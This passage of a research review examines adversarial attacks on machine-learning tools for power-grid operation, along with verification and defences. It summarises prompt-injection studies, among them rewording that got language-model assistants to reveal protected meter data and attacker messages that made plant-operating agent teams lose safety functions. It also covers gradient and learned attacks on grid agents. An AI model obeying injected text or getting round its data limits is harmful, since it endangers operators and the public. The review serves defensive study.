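For the second threat, each model held data about utilities' electricity meters and was supposed to reveal only summaries. All five refused a plain request for the data in each of 100 tests, but revealed everything in each of 100 tests when Li and colleagues reworded the request. The data were public statistics, but a control-room assistant might hold the network's layout and line data, which an attacker could use for false data injection.

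### Tests of newer language models

Newer models resist some of these attacks better. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tests attacks hidden in computer security logs, reports that the kind of models companies now use in production block direct injection patterns much more often. Li and colleagues' perfect attack success rates are therefore a poor guide to current models.

Indirect injection is still a problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks on general office and computer tasks, and a substantial fraction succeeded. More capable models were not necessarily more robust, and models rarely refused the injected instructions openly. The tasks did not involve power grids, but a grid assistant that reads outside documents would face the same problem.

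The test closest to a control room simulates a nuclear power plant. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of five language-model agents ran the plant while an attacker sent them messages, posing for example as a regulator, manager or supplier. Each attack lasted up to ten messages and succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, regardless of how dangerous the agents' answers sounded.

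Lee and colleagues ran the same 149 attacks against four leading models. Between 13 and 18 attacks (8.7 to 12.1%) succeeded against each model. No attack defeated all four models, but about a third defeated at least one. An attacker who does not know which model is in use might therefore have to try many attacks, and an operator who tests one model learns little about another. Extra safeguards that protected one model could make another more vulnerable.

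A real attacker might succeed more often than this, because the attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to each model's weaknesses. But the rates could be too high, because some attacks began during a simulated accident, when a team might lose a safety function without any attack. The simulated plant is also highly simplified, and there was no human team for comparison.

### Assistants that read, advise or act

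The possible harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do with its answer. An assistant that only reads and summarises can omit a real warning or report a false one. For example, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) used Claude Code, an assistant built on a language model, to look for attacks in the device logs of a simulated grid. It found 13 of 18 attack periods and raised false alarms in 16 of 180 normal ones. The study measured accuracy and did not test prompt injection. An attacker who can write to the logs might also be able to insert text that makes the assistant miss more attacks.

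An advisory assistant can propose a harmful action, but a person still has to accept it. The operator tools described earlier, such as EPRI's aLLarMa, mostly read data or give advice.

Rafy lists four research systems that carry out actions (GAIA, PowerAgent, Grid-Agent and GridMind) and one, ChatGrid, that only answers questions and displays data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes such agents as language models connected to conventional programs that simulate or calculate the state of a network, so their actions do not necessarily involve operating a real grid. The *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) uses a language model to schedule household appliances. It screens requests for prompt injection before they reach the model, but its evaluation included only legitimate requests, so the screening was not tested.

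There is still little evidence of how often prompt injection would make a current model issue a harmful grid command. Rafy's simulation uses an 84% rate of unsafe proposals under attack, which Rafy chose rather than measured on a language model. *SiLR* (2026) tested real agents whose proposed actions had to pass a separate check, and none of 60 attacks succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 6%. The check rejected many more proposals during prompt injection, which suggests that the injected text influenced the agents and that the limits on their actions prevented harm.

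## How a model's exposure is measured

None of the 60 attacks in the *SiLR* experiment succeeded, but no test with a limited number of attempts can rule out that another attack would succeed. Engineers can collect three kinds of evidence about a trained model, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on test data | How often the model is right on inputs like those in the test | How the model handles inputs that an attacker has chosen |
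| A failure found by an attack | At least one harmful input exists | How many others exist, and whether a real attacker could produce them |
| A proof for a region of inputs | No input in the region causes the failure | Inputs outside the region, and other kinds of failure |

### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose that a model reads the loading of one line, x, as a fraction of the line's limit. It calculates the score

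0.3 − max(0, 2x − 1)

and labels the grid "secure" if the score is above zero. The true loading is 0.45, the grid is secure, and an attacker can change the reading by up to 0.25.

A gradient attack starts by calculating how the score responds to a small change in x. At x = 0.45, the score does not change, because 2x − 1 is negative and the maximum stays at zero. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the attack no direction in which to move x. The attack fails, even though a reading of 0.70 is within the attacker's limits and would give a score of −0.1, causing a false alarm.

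If a model had only one input, an engineer could find a false alarm by trying a few values. With 20 inputs and ten values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, point out that gradient attacks reveal weaknesses only at certain points, and that random sampling always leaves some risk of a wrong label. A failed attack is better evidence that a model is robust if the same method has misled similar models, but it is not a guarantee.

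### Three ways to disturb an agent

Tjhay and colleagues used three programs to falsify what their topology agent reads.

- The random program imitates faulty equipment. At each five-minute step, it introduces a new fault with a fixed probability, which they varied from 20 to 100%. It picks one reading of generation, demand or line flow. In a fifth of cases it sets the reading to zero, as if the meter had stopped reporting, and otherwise it multiplies the reading by a random positive factor. A fault lasts 30 minutes on average, so at the highest setting about six faults are active at any time.
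- The gradient program attacks at every step. It estimates the gradient from the agent's answers and takes several small steps that make the agent's best action less attractive, keeping every input within 10% of its true value.
- The learned program uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how to attack. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or use a single gradient step to push the agent towards a particular action.

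If L(s) is the value that the agent assigns to its best action in state s, the gradient program's estimate for input i is

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + 0.01eᵢ) − L(s − 0.01eᵢ)] / 0.02

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The program needs two answers from the agent for every input, each time it estimates the gradient.

Tjhay and colleagues compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one. They measured the lost reward, the number of steps before the grid failed and the number of decisions that changed. They also scored how similar each new action was to the original, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same action), based on how many switch positions and substations the two actions share.

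| Program | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Average similarity of the new action | Reward and survival compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault | 6.1 | 0.005 | Above 90% |
| Random, 100% chance of a new fault | 33.7 | 0.004 | At least one of them below 90% |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | Above 90% |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | Below 30% |

The learned program changed only about 60% more decisions than the random program did at its highest setting, but it did far more damage, so the number of changed decisions is a poor guide to harm. The similarity between the changed and original actions is not a reliable guide either, because the random faults led to actions that had almost nothing in common with the originals, and most of these did little harm.

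To find the agent's weak points, Tjhay and colleagues also recorded how often a disturbance to each reading coincided with a changed decision. Under the gradient program, this happened especially often for line flows and the demand at substation 9. That only suggests these readings are weak points, because the program alters every reading at every step. The researchers counted only unusually large changes, but other readings changed at the same time and could have caused the different decision.

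### Why reward per action can rise under attack

An attack can also make an agent switch lines unnecessarily, which costs money and wears out equipment even if the grid keeps running. To measure this, Tjhay and colleagues divided the total reward by the number of steps in which the agent acted. Random faults lowered this ratio considerably because the agent needed more actions to earn a similar reward, but under the gradient program it rose to more than 120% of its normal value.

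An agent that acts less often can score higher on this measure while doing a worse job. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 1,000 with 50 actions, or 20 per action. If it earns 950 with 38 actions under attack, its reward per action rises to 25, which is 125% of normal, although its total reward falls by 5%.

Unless the total reward rose, the agent must have acted at least a sixth less often under the gradient program. This is possible even though fewer than two decisions per thousand changed. If the agent normally intervenes in ten of every thousand steps, suppressing 1.7 of those interventions is enough. A count per thousand steps can therefore make an attack look negligible when it affects a substantial share of the agent's interventions.

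The agent's total reward and survival time, which both stayed above 90%, are better evidence that it withstood the attack than its higher reward per action. Tjhay and colleagues count the higher reward per action as a further sign, but the agent may have skipped actions that the grid needed.

### Measuring recovery

Tjhay and colleagues distinguish robustness (maintaining performance under a disturbance) from resilience (recovering after performance drops). They measure how long the reward falls, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance. In one example under the gradient program, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours).

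Another measure compares the grid's state with its state in the undisturbed run. On this measure, recovery took an average of 1,057 steps, or almost four days, under the learned program, compared with 288 to 339 steps under random faults.

The reward measures rank the programs differently. The learned program was by far the most damaging, yet it caused the fewest drops in reward per thousand steps, and its deepest drops were the smallest. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst failures leave no recovery to measure. The recovery time also ends at the highest later reward, even if the agent has not regained its normal performance. Operators should therefore read these figures only alongside the survival time.

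The averages are also rather imprecise. As random faults became more frequent, the area between the reward curves went from 47 to 146, then to 55, 111 and 78, with no clear trend. All the results come from one agent on a 14-bus grid.

### Searching for a model's largest errors

An engineer can also look for real grid conditions in which a model is badly wrong, without falsifying any reading. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) does this for a model that approximates AC power flow on a 14-bus grid. The model is a graph neural network, which represents the grid as points and connections and passes information between connected points. It has about 7.5 million parameters, and Parker trained it on 48,600 solved examples.

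If x is the list of generator settings, the search solves

maximise y_model(x) − y_true(x), with x within the grid's normal limits

where y is one output, such as the voltage at a chosen bus, and y_true comes from the exact power-flow equations. A second run minimises the same difference to find errors in the opposite direction. Demand stayed fixed, so the search could change only the generators' power and voltage settings.

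Engineers state such results per unit, as multiples of a reference value, so a voltage of 0.94 per unit is 94% of nominal. The largest errors were 3.7 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage. The lower voltage limit on this grid is 0.94 per unit, so an error of 0.08 could hide a serious violation. The voltage errors were generally larger when the model overestimated the voltage, which is more dangerous than underestimating it when the true voltage is low.

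Parker then searched for the smallest change to a training example that would make the model predict a permitted voltage of at least 0.94 when the true voltage was 0.90 or less. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough. In most of the successful searches, the change involved no more than two inputs.

The model's mean squared error was 0.7 across the 87 points from both kinds of search, compared with 0.0003 on the training data. Parker selected these points for their large errors, so the gap of more than 2,000 times shows that average error is a poor guide to the worst case, but not how often such large errors occur.

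The search is not guaranteed to find the worst point. The solver improves a starting point step by step and can stop at the largest error nearby even if a larger one exists elsewhere. It also assumes that the model is a smooth function, which it is not. Only 64 of the 90 searches for a small change produced a usable result, and the other 26 don't show that the model is accurate in those cases.

Parker recalculates the true power flow at every point, so an attacker could not cause these errors just by falsifying a meter and would have to change the generators' settings. But a dispatch program that relies on the model could reach such a point without an attacker, because its search for the cheapest settings may select ones the model wrongly treats as permitted.

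### A proof with one neuron

The expression max(0, 2x − 1) in the one-line model is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Many neural networks consist of layers of such neurons. Their other operations are addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so the only difficulty for a proof is that each neuron can be on or off.

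Call the neuron's input u = 2x − 1 and its output z. If the reading lies between 0.20 and 0.70, u lies between −0.6 and 0.4. The neuron is then equivalent to these conditions:

- z ≥ u and z ≥ 0
- z ≤ u + 0.6(1 − r)
- z ≤ 0.4r
- r is either 0 or 1

If r = 0, the third line forces z to be zero, and the neuron is off. If r = 1, the first two lines force z to equal u, and the neuron is on. The solver minimizes the score, 0.3 − z, in both cases. The score is 0.3 with the neuron off, but with the neuron on, z can reach 0.4, which lowers the score to −0.1 at a reading of 0.70 and reveals the false alarm that the gradient attack missed.

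If the attacker can change the reading by only 0.15, the reading cannot exceed 0.60, and the lowest possible score is 0.1. This proves that no reading in the range causes a false alarm, because the two cases cover every possibility. The solver can also find the smallest change that would cause a false alarm, which is 0.20.

This kind of problem is called a mixed-integer linear program because some variables must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of neurons being on or off. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but solving time can still grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

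### Regions without adversarial examples

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied this method to models that label a grid state secure or insecure. For each test state, the solver looks for the smallest change in the inputs that alters the label. Any smaller change is then certain to leave the label the same. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis believed their work was the first to prove such guarantees for power systems.

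A changed label may be correct, because the grid itself may have crossed from secure to insecure. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore recalculated the true label with conventional methods and counted a case as an adversarial example only if the model's label was wrong. The table gives results for the networks in which they had set 80% of the weights to zero. A change of 1% means 1% of an input's normal range.

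| Test grid and criterion | Inputs | Neurons | Accuracy on test data | Correctly labelled states that a change of up to 1% can turn into errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, N-1 security, DC | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 162 buses, N-1 security, DC | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | Under 1% |
| 14 buses, N-1 security and stability, AC | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | Under 1% |
| 162 buses, N-1 security with uncertain demand and wind, AC | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

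The last model was right nine times out of ten, but tiny changes to almost a third of the test states could produce errors. That share would probably be lower in daily operation, because the data was deliberately generated to include many states close to the boundary between secure and insecure.

High accuracy alone can also be misleading. Only 15 of the 1,500 test states for the 14-bus model were secure, so a model that classified every state as insecure would have been 99% accurate. The trained model misclassified three of the 15 secure states as insecure.

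A solver can prove that a model's label stays the same throughout a region even if the label is wrong for part of it. For the 9-bus grid, the solver proved that one model labels every state "secure" if no input exceeds 32.7% of its range. But the truly secure region extended only to about 31.7%, so the model must label some insecure states between those limits "secure".

Removing weights made the proofs much faster and reduced accuracy only slightly. On the 9-bus grid, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, while one proof took 2.1 seconds instead of 473. On the 162-bus grid with the DC approximation, the solver took 22 seconds for the reduced network and had not finished the full one after 50 minutes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also added 1,152 of the solver's counterexamples to the 9-bus training data, which raised accuracy to 99.5% and reduced the share of states that a 1% change could turn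 into errors from 1.3% to 0.7%.

### Faster proofs with looser bounds

Newer methods start with bound propagation, which calculates a range that is certain to contain the model's output. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is complete without checking every combination of neurons.

The quality of the proof depends on how tight the range is. Suppose that the one-line model has another neuron and its score is

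0.3 − max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2x)

For readings between 0.40 and 0.60, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting both maximums gives a lower bound of −0.1, which does not rule out a false alarm. But the two neurons can't both be on at once, so the true minimum is 0.1.

CROWN, a widely used family of methods, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It replaces the bent curve of a neuron with straight lines above and below it. In this example, the upper lines are

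max(0, 2x − 1) ≤ ½(2x − 1) + 0.1

max(0, 1 − 2x) ≤ ½(1 − 2x) + 0.1

When the method adds them, the terms with x cancel, and together the neurons can subtract at most 0.2. The lower bound is now 0.1, so the proof succeeds. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the curves accumulate through the layers.

A lower bound below zero therefore means either that the model fails or that the bound is too loose. Su and Zhao call this result "unknown". An incomplete verifier stops there. A complete verifier divides the problem into smaller cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. It always reaches an answer eventually, but may take too long to be useful.

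In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) compared the verifier α,β-CROWN with Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons to choose generator outputs for a 300-bus grid under the DC approximation. They checked whether any of 68 generators would exceed its limit when each demand could vary by 25%.

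At the generators' real limits, both programs found a violation, α,β-CROWN in about 6 seconds and Gurobi in 35. The network was free of violations only after Chevalier and colleagues raised the limits by 20%. α,β-CROWN proved this in 18 seconds, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. α,β-CROWN may be faster partly because it runs on a graphics processor. The results also show that finding a failure can be much easier than proving that none exists.

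Su and Zhao use the same verifier during operation planning. Their learned model estimates whether the generators in a 500-bus grid will stay synchronised after a fault, which normally requires a simulation of several seconds or more. The verifier tests whether the estimate stays on the safe side for every permitted error in the forecasts of demand and renewable output, and the planning method adjusts its safety margin based on the result. The verifier's proof covers only the model's estimate, so it does not correct the model if it is wrong about how the grid responds to a fault.

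### Worst-case violations in AC optimal power flow

Verification is harder with the AC equations because they add products and squares to a problem that already includes on-off neurons. According to Chevalier and colleagues, earlier exact methods took up to five hours even for small grids. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used bound propagation on grids with 57 to 793 buses. Their main networks have 300 to 750 neurons and predict the voltage at every bus. The line flows and generator outputs follow from these voltages.

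They trained two versions of each network. One used an ordinary loss with penalties for violations on the training examples. For the other, they calculated CROWN bounds during training and added to the loss the worst violation those bounds allowed. They then searched for the smallest violation limit that α,β-CROWN could prove, lowering the limit after each proof and raising it after a counterexample or timeout. The whole search had 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones.

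The table compares the largest voltage violation among 5,000 test cases with the proven upper bound, both per unit.

| Buses | Ordinary training, test data | Ordinary training, proven bound | Worst-case training, test data | Worst-case training, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

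The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound. For the ordinary 793-bus network, that range is 0.01 to 53, which is too wide to be of much use to an operator. After worst-case training, it is 0.05 to 0.35. The narrower range locates the worst case much more precisely, but the 150-fold drop in the bound does not show that the network became 150 times safer. The training is designed to lower the bound, and the bound can fall partly because the network becomes easier to analyse. The largest violation on the 793-bus test data rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

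Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 per unit may still be too much for widespread use. Their strongest result is on the 57-bus grid, where the bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero. The model therefore cannot overload a line on that grid for any demand in the tested range, provided the real voltages match its predictions.

The other bounds probably still overstate the true worst case by a lot. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of demand, the bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even in very small ranges. The tested range also lets each demand vary independently between 60 and 100% of its nominal value, but real demands tend to rise and fall together, so some of the worst cases may never occur.

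They also tested networks that predict only the generators' settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow program. These networks satisfied the demand at every bus, and narrowing the range of demand reduced nearly all of their proven violations to almost zero. But the verifier cannot analyze the repeated calculations of a conventional solver, so it could not bound the resulting line flows. A network that predicts all the voltages makes those flows verifiable, but it leaves small imbalances at individual buses and takes longer to train. Worst-case training of the 793-bus voltage network took 28 hours, compared with 20 for the ordinary version.

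### From one calculation to a working grid

A proof usually covers a region in which every input can move by the same small amount, which rarely matches an attacker's real access. Someone who controls three meters has less freedom than that over most inputs, but may be able to change those three by much more. The region can also include impossible states. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched for the largest wind output that their 9-bus models would accept and found values of 97 to 99% of the wind farm's capacity. Requiring generation to match demand lowered this to 89 to 90%, closer to the true limit of 92.5%.

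Unlike a test of accuracy, a proof would also rule out a backdoor whose trigger stays within the proven region, because the proof holds for the model's parameters regardless of how they were produced. The operator still has to make sure that the verified parameters are the ones in use.

Parker, like Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, treats a changed input as a real change in the grid, so falsified readings need separate treatment. A proof that small input changes cannot alter the output also helps against false readings, but only for changes within the region the proof covers.

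Model size is another limit. The largest network with a completed proof in these studies had about 1,000 neurons, and none of the proofs covers a graph neural network like the one Parker searched.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. Tjhay and colleagues relate their measures to two properties in the standard, stability and reachability. Stability means that the output stays consistent and performance holds up when the input varies. They measure it by how many decisions change and how similar the new actions are to the originals. Reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a failure state, and they measure it by the number of steps before the grid fails.

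These measurements use the standard's properties, but they come from a limited number of simulated runs, not formal proofs. The regions that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated are closer to a formal proof of stability, but they concern only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. None of the proofs described here establishes reachability for a topology agent, which would require following the agent's actions and the grid's responses over many steps. Tjhay and colleagues simulated this interaction, but without a dispatcher.

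According to Tjhay and colleagues, the standard applies mainly to classification and regression and contains no performance metrics for its properties. They provide some of the missing metrics for reinforcement-learning agents but have not yet set thresholds for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use. They propose to set these with the people who would make that decision.

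## How the exposure is reduced

Engineers who find a harmful input can try to stop attackers from producing it, change the model so that the input no longer causes an error, or limit the damage the error can do. One kind of measure can still help if the others fail.

### Protecting the data

Authentication protects measurements on their way to the control centre. The meter or terminal unit attaches a code to each message, calculated from the reading and a secret key, and the control centre rejects any message whose code does not match. Authentication does not help if the attacker controls the meter itself, because the meter will attach a valid code to a false reading. Some equipment also lacks authentication. For example, a common protocol for phasor measurement units has no adequate security mechanisms (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for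 False Data Injection Attack Detection*).

Operators can also rule out hidden false data injection by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state, but in a large grid this requires new hardware or extra work at many substations. Learned detectors appeal to researchers partly because they run in the control centre and need neither.

A trained model may need a different selection of protected meters. Suppose a linear model has ten inputs with weights of 0.5 and 90 with weights of 0.05. An attacker who changes every input by 0.02 in the most harmful direction can move the score by 0.19. Protecting the ten most influential inputs reduces this to 0.09, while protecting ten of the others reduces it only to 0.18. If all the weights were the same size, the choice would not matter. The ranking of inputs by influence can also change when engineers retrain the model, and in a nonlinear model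 it changes with the state of the grid.

CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises owners to know where training data are stored and to control who can change them. When engineers collect the data, they can also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that would change if the file were later altered. A fingerprint cannot reveal readings that were already false when they arrived, so engineers also need to compare the readings with other records. If they keep old versions of the model, they can return to one trained before the data were corrupted.

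Comparing independent sources works for live data too. Suppose three weather services forecast 70, 71 and 73°F, and the operator uses the median, 71. An attacker who falsifies one forecast can raise the median to 73 at most. If the operator relied on a single service, there would be no such limit on the error. Even 2°F could matter, because a change of 1°F moved the Swiss load forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. The comparison also fails if all the services resell the same forecast.

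### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs by including them in its training. With the same symbols as before, it looks for the parameters that solve

minimise over θ: the average over all examples of [ maximum of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training looks for model parameters that minimize the highest loss an attacker can cause by altering the inputs. In practice, a program attacks the current model, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, and repeats both steps. It has to calculate new attacks each time because every adjustment changes which inputs are harmful.

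In a linear model, the largest possible change in the score is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights. If the inputs carry useful information, smaller weights can make the model less accurate on unaltered data.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*. They trained a network to sort simulated voltage and current signals into 17 classes, such as sags, spikes and flicker. Their attack looks for the smallest change to a signal that alters the network's label. The network misclassified 98% of the attacked signals, with changes that averaged only 0.5% of the signal's size. They then retrained the network on a mixture of unaltered and attacked signals.

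| Rounds of retraining | Accuracy on unaltered signals | Accuracy on attacked signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 93.3% |

Nearly all the benefit came in the first round. The next nine rounds gained three percentage points on attacked signals and lost eight on unaltered ones. These averages are imprecise, with a spread of 6 to 11 points between runs. The paper's text also gives slightly different final figures of 81.3% and 94.1%.

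The 93% overstates the protection, because Tian and colleagues calculated the attacked signals only once, against the original network. An attacker who knew about the retraining would calculate new ones. In a second measurement, which is closer to that case, the smallest change that misled the retrained network was about three times as large after three rounds as before. If it started at 0.5% of the signal's size, it was still only about 1.5%. The network also did better on attacked signals than on unaltered ones, so it had probably learned to recognise traces of this particular attack.

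Protection against one attack may not extend to another. When Tian and colleagues trained the network on signals altered by the gradient-sign method, which made much larger changes, the network could become easier to mislead. They also found a single pattern that misled the network on 74% of the signals it was added to. The pattern worked about as well when they calculated it on a substitute network, but changes tailored to each signal and calculated this way succeeded only 4 to 5% of the time. An attacker without access to the real network would therefore prefer the single pattern, but Tian and colleagues did not test the retrained network against it. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues retrained the topology agent against random line cuts, this did not prepare it for a trained attacker.

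Li and colleagues ran a harder test on a false-data detector in a simulated 118-bus grid. Their attacker knew the retrained detector's parameters, calculated new attacks against it and kept every change consistent with the DC network equations. The ranges in the table cover three attack step sizes.

| Falsified readings, out of 186 | Detected without defence | Detected after adversarial training |
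|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1–4% | 6–15% |
| 80 | 11–19% | 43–47% |
| 85 | 4–7% | 61–64% |
| 90 | 4–13% | 62–69% |

Even in the best case, the retrained detector missed almost a third of the attacks. Oddly, it caught more when the attacker controlled more readings. This may be because Li and colleagues chose the readings at random for each row. The attacker's search may also have missed changes that would have worked, in which case the higher figures overstate how well the defence works.

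Adversarial training took about 650 seconds instead of 10, because the program had to search in every round for attacks that satisfied the network equations. Training would take longer on a national grid. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on data without these attacks from 98.9% to 96.5%.

### Randomised inputs

Li and colleagues prefer a defence that needs less computation and makes the detector's input unpredictable. They add zeros before or after the list of 186 readings, choosing the position at random each time. With two zeros, the readings can start in the first, second or third place. The detector trains on all three arrangements, so it learns to recognise false data in each. An attacker has to calculate changes to the readings without knowing which arrangement the detector will use.

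If a change worked in only one arrangement, the detector would catch a fraction

1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

of the attacks, where m is the number of readings and P is the length of the padded list. For m = 186 and P = 188, this is two thirds. An attacker who had to deceive the detector ten times in a row would succeed about once in 59,000 attempts, so random padding would hinder a lasting deception much more than a single false reading.

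The real detection rates did not follow the formula, because some changes worked in several arrangements. Li and colleagues report these rates only in graphs, but say that detection improved markedly after one or two added zeros and by smaller amounts after that. Accuracy on data without these attacks fell to about 96%. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and could know how the padding worked, but calculated each attack for only one arrangement. Li and colleagues did not test changes designed for several arrangements at once, but concede that an attacker could eventually evade the detector with them, though probably with less effect on the state estimate.

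They also tried to train a second network to recognise the altered false data, but its training never converged on a reliable solution. The altered readings have to satisfy the same equations as ordinary false data injection, so they look much like other false readings. In image recognition, attacks often leave unnatural patterns that a second network can detect.

Sánchez and colleagues detect intrusions in Modbus TCP, an old industrial communications protocol that many substations still use. They change the device address at random in each session, so their detector can't learn to associate an address with an attack and relies more on the content of the messages. The detector remained 95% accurate, though this alone does not show how well it would withstand an attacker who knew about the changing addresses.

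### Training with the grid's equations

The training loss of a physics-informed neural network measures both prediction error and how far the output departs from known physical relationships. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network to estimate the voltage at every bus from the power entering or leaving the grid there. Its loss combines errors in the voltages, errors in the resulting currents and departures from values that should stay constant.

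The currents follow from the voltages through the equation I = YV, where the matrix Y describes the network. If V̂ is the estimate and V the true voltage, the error in the currents is

YV̂ − YV = Y(V̂ − V)

The physics term therefore contains the same voltage errors, weighted by their effect on the currents. It discourages estimates in which neighbouring voltages do not fit together. But it applies only during training and does not check whether a reading is true when the estimator is in use.

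Falas and colleagues raised the power readings at one bus by 10%, then 20%, then 30%. They compared the estimator with an ordinary neural network tuned in the same way.

| Simulated grid | Reduction in error, normal use | Reduction in error, false readings |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 57% | Up to 93% |
| 118 buses | 83% | Up to 76% |

The advantage grew under attack on the smaller grid, but on the larger one it was already greater without an attack. The 76% may therefore reflect a better estimator in general, and is weak evidence of special protection against attacks. The attack was also simple. It changed one bus without adjusting the others, and it was not designed to mislead either network. On the larger grid, a 30% change at the targeted bus adds about 34 megawatts that no other reading accounts for, which an ordinary consistency check might catch.

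The 2026 estimator faced a more capable attacker. Falas and colleagues trained it only on data without attacks and let the training adjust the weight of each part of the loss. If Lₘ is one part, such as the error in the angles, it contributes

½e^(−2sₘ)Lₘ + sₘ

where sₘ is a number that training adjusts along with the network's parameters. A larger sₘ reduces the weight of that part but also adds to the total. Without further limits, the best value satisfies

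e^(−2sₘ) = 1/Lₘ

so a part with a large remaining error receives a small weight, and the weight rises as the error falls. An extra term prevents the weights of the physical equations from becoming too small compared with the others.

The attacker knew the grid's equations and alarm limits and changed the power readings in one area by up to 75% to shift the grid's apparent state as far as possible. In the stricter of two tests, the false readings also had to leave nearly the same residual at each bus as genuine ones. The estimator's error was 38% lower than a fixed-weight version's in the first test and 61% lower in the second, although its training data contained no attacks of this kind. But the attacker did not use the estimator's parameters or outputs, so the tests do not show how well it would withstand changes designed to mislead it.

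The average error also covers all 118 buses, although each attack falsified the state of only 10 to 16, so part of the improvement may come from keeping the error from spreading to other buses. A more basic difficulty is that the false readings nearly fit another possible state of the grid, and a real change to that state would produce almost the same readings. An estimator that disregards the false change might therefore also miss the real one. Falas and colleagues did not test whether it would.

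| Defence | Result | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a signal classifier, Tian and colleagues | Accuracy on attacked signals rose from 2% to 93% | No, but a second test recalculated the attack |
| Adversarial training of a false-data detector, Li and colleagues | Detection rose from 1–19% to 6–69% | Yes |
| Random padding, Li and colleagues | Detection rose markedly | Yes, but the attack targeted only one arrangement |
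| Physics-informed estimator of 2025, Falas and colleagues | Up to 93% less error than an ordinary network | No |
| Physics-informed estimator of 2026, Falas and colleagues | 55% less error overall than with fixed weights | No, only the grid and its alarm limits |

The smallest improvement in the table was measured in one of the hardest tests. The studies use different tasks and measures, so the table does not rank the defences. Still, an operator should give little weight to a high score from a test in which the attacker did not know the defence.

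### Checks, limits and fallbacks

A check that simulates each proposed action, like Malik's, can miss an overload if it uses the same false readings as the model. A safety margin helps when the falsification is small. In the earlier example of a line with a limit of 100 megawatts, a simulation based on false data predicted a flow of 95, although the true flow would have been 104. A check that required the predicted flow to stay below 90 would have rejected the action.

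Keeping a tenth of every line's capacity in reserve as a margin could cancel much of the benefit of topology optimisation, since TenneT's simpler switching plans cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. Adding a second, independent measurement of the most heavily loaded lines would often be cheaper than holding back that capacity.

Operators can also limit what a model may command. They could cap the megawatts that an automatic tool may activate in each interval, or bar it from opening certain breakers. These limits work even when all the data are false, provided the attacker cannot change them. They would also block a large action in a real emergency, so a person needs a way to override them. Limits built into a model's output can work too. The LOOP-LC model, for example, stayed within the grid's limits after poisoning. A model can also be trained to reduce the violations that a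 verifier cannot rule out, which gives a similar but weaker guarantee.

CISA recommends sending data out to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then can't use it to reach the breakers. This arrangement suits forecasting and maintenance planning, but it is harder to use with a tool that acts automatically, because the tool's commands have to travel back into the control network.

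A fallback returns the task to conventional software or manual operation. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for this in advance and to include ways of bypassing the AI system in their emergency plans. If an operator switches to a conventional load forecast when the error exceeds 5%, an attacker who keeps the error at 4% would not trigger the switch, even though 4% is more than the 3% reserve in Chen and colleagues' simulated Swiss system. A lower threshold would catch this error but also cause more unnecessary switches. The fallback also has to use different data, or the attacker may mislead both forecasts.

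### Human approval

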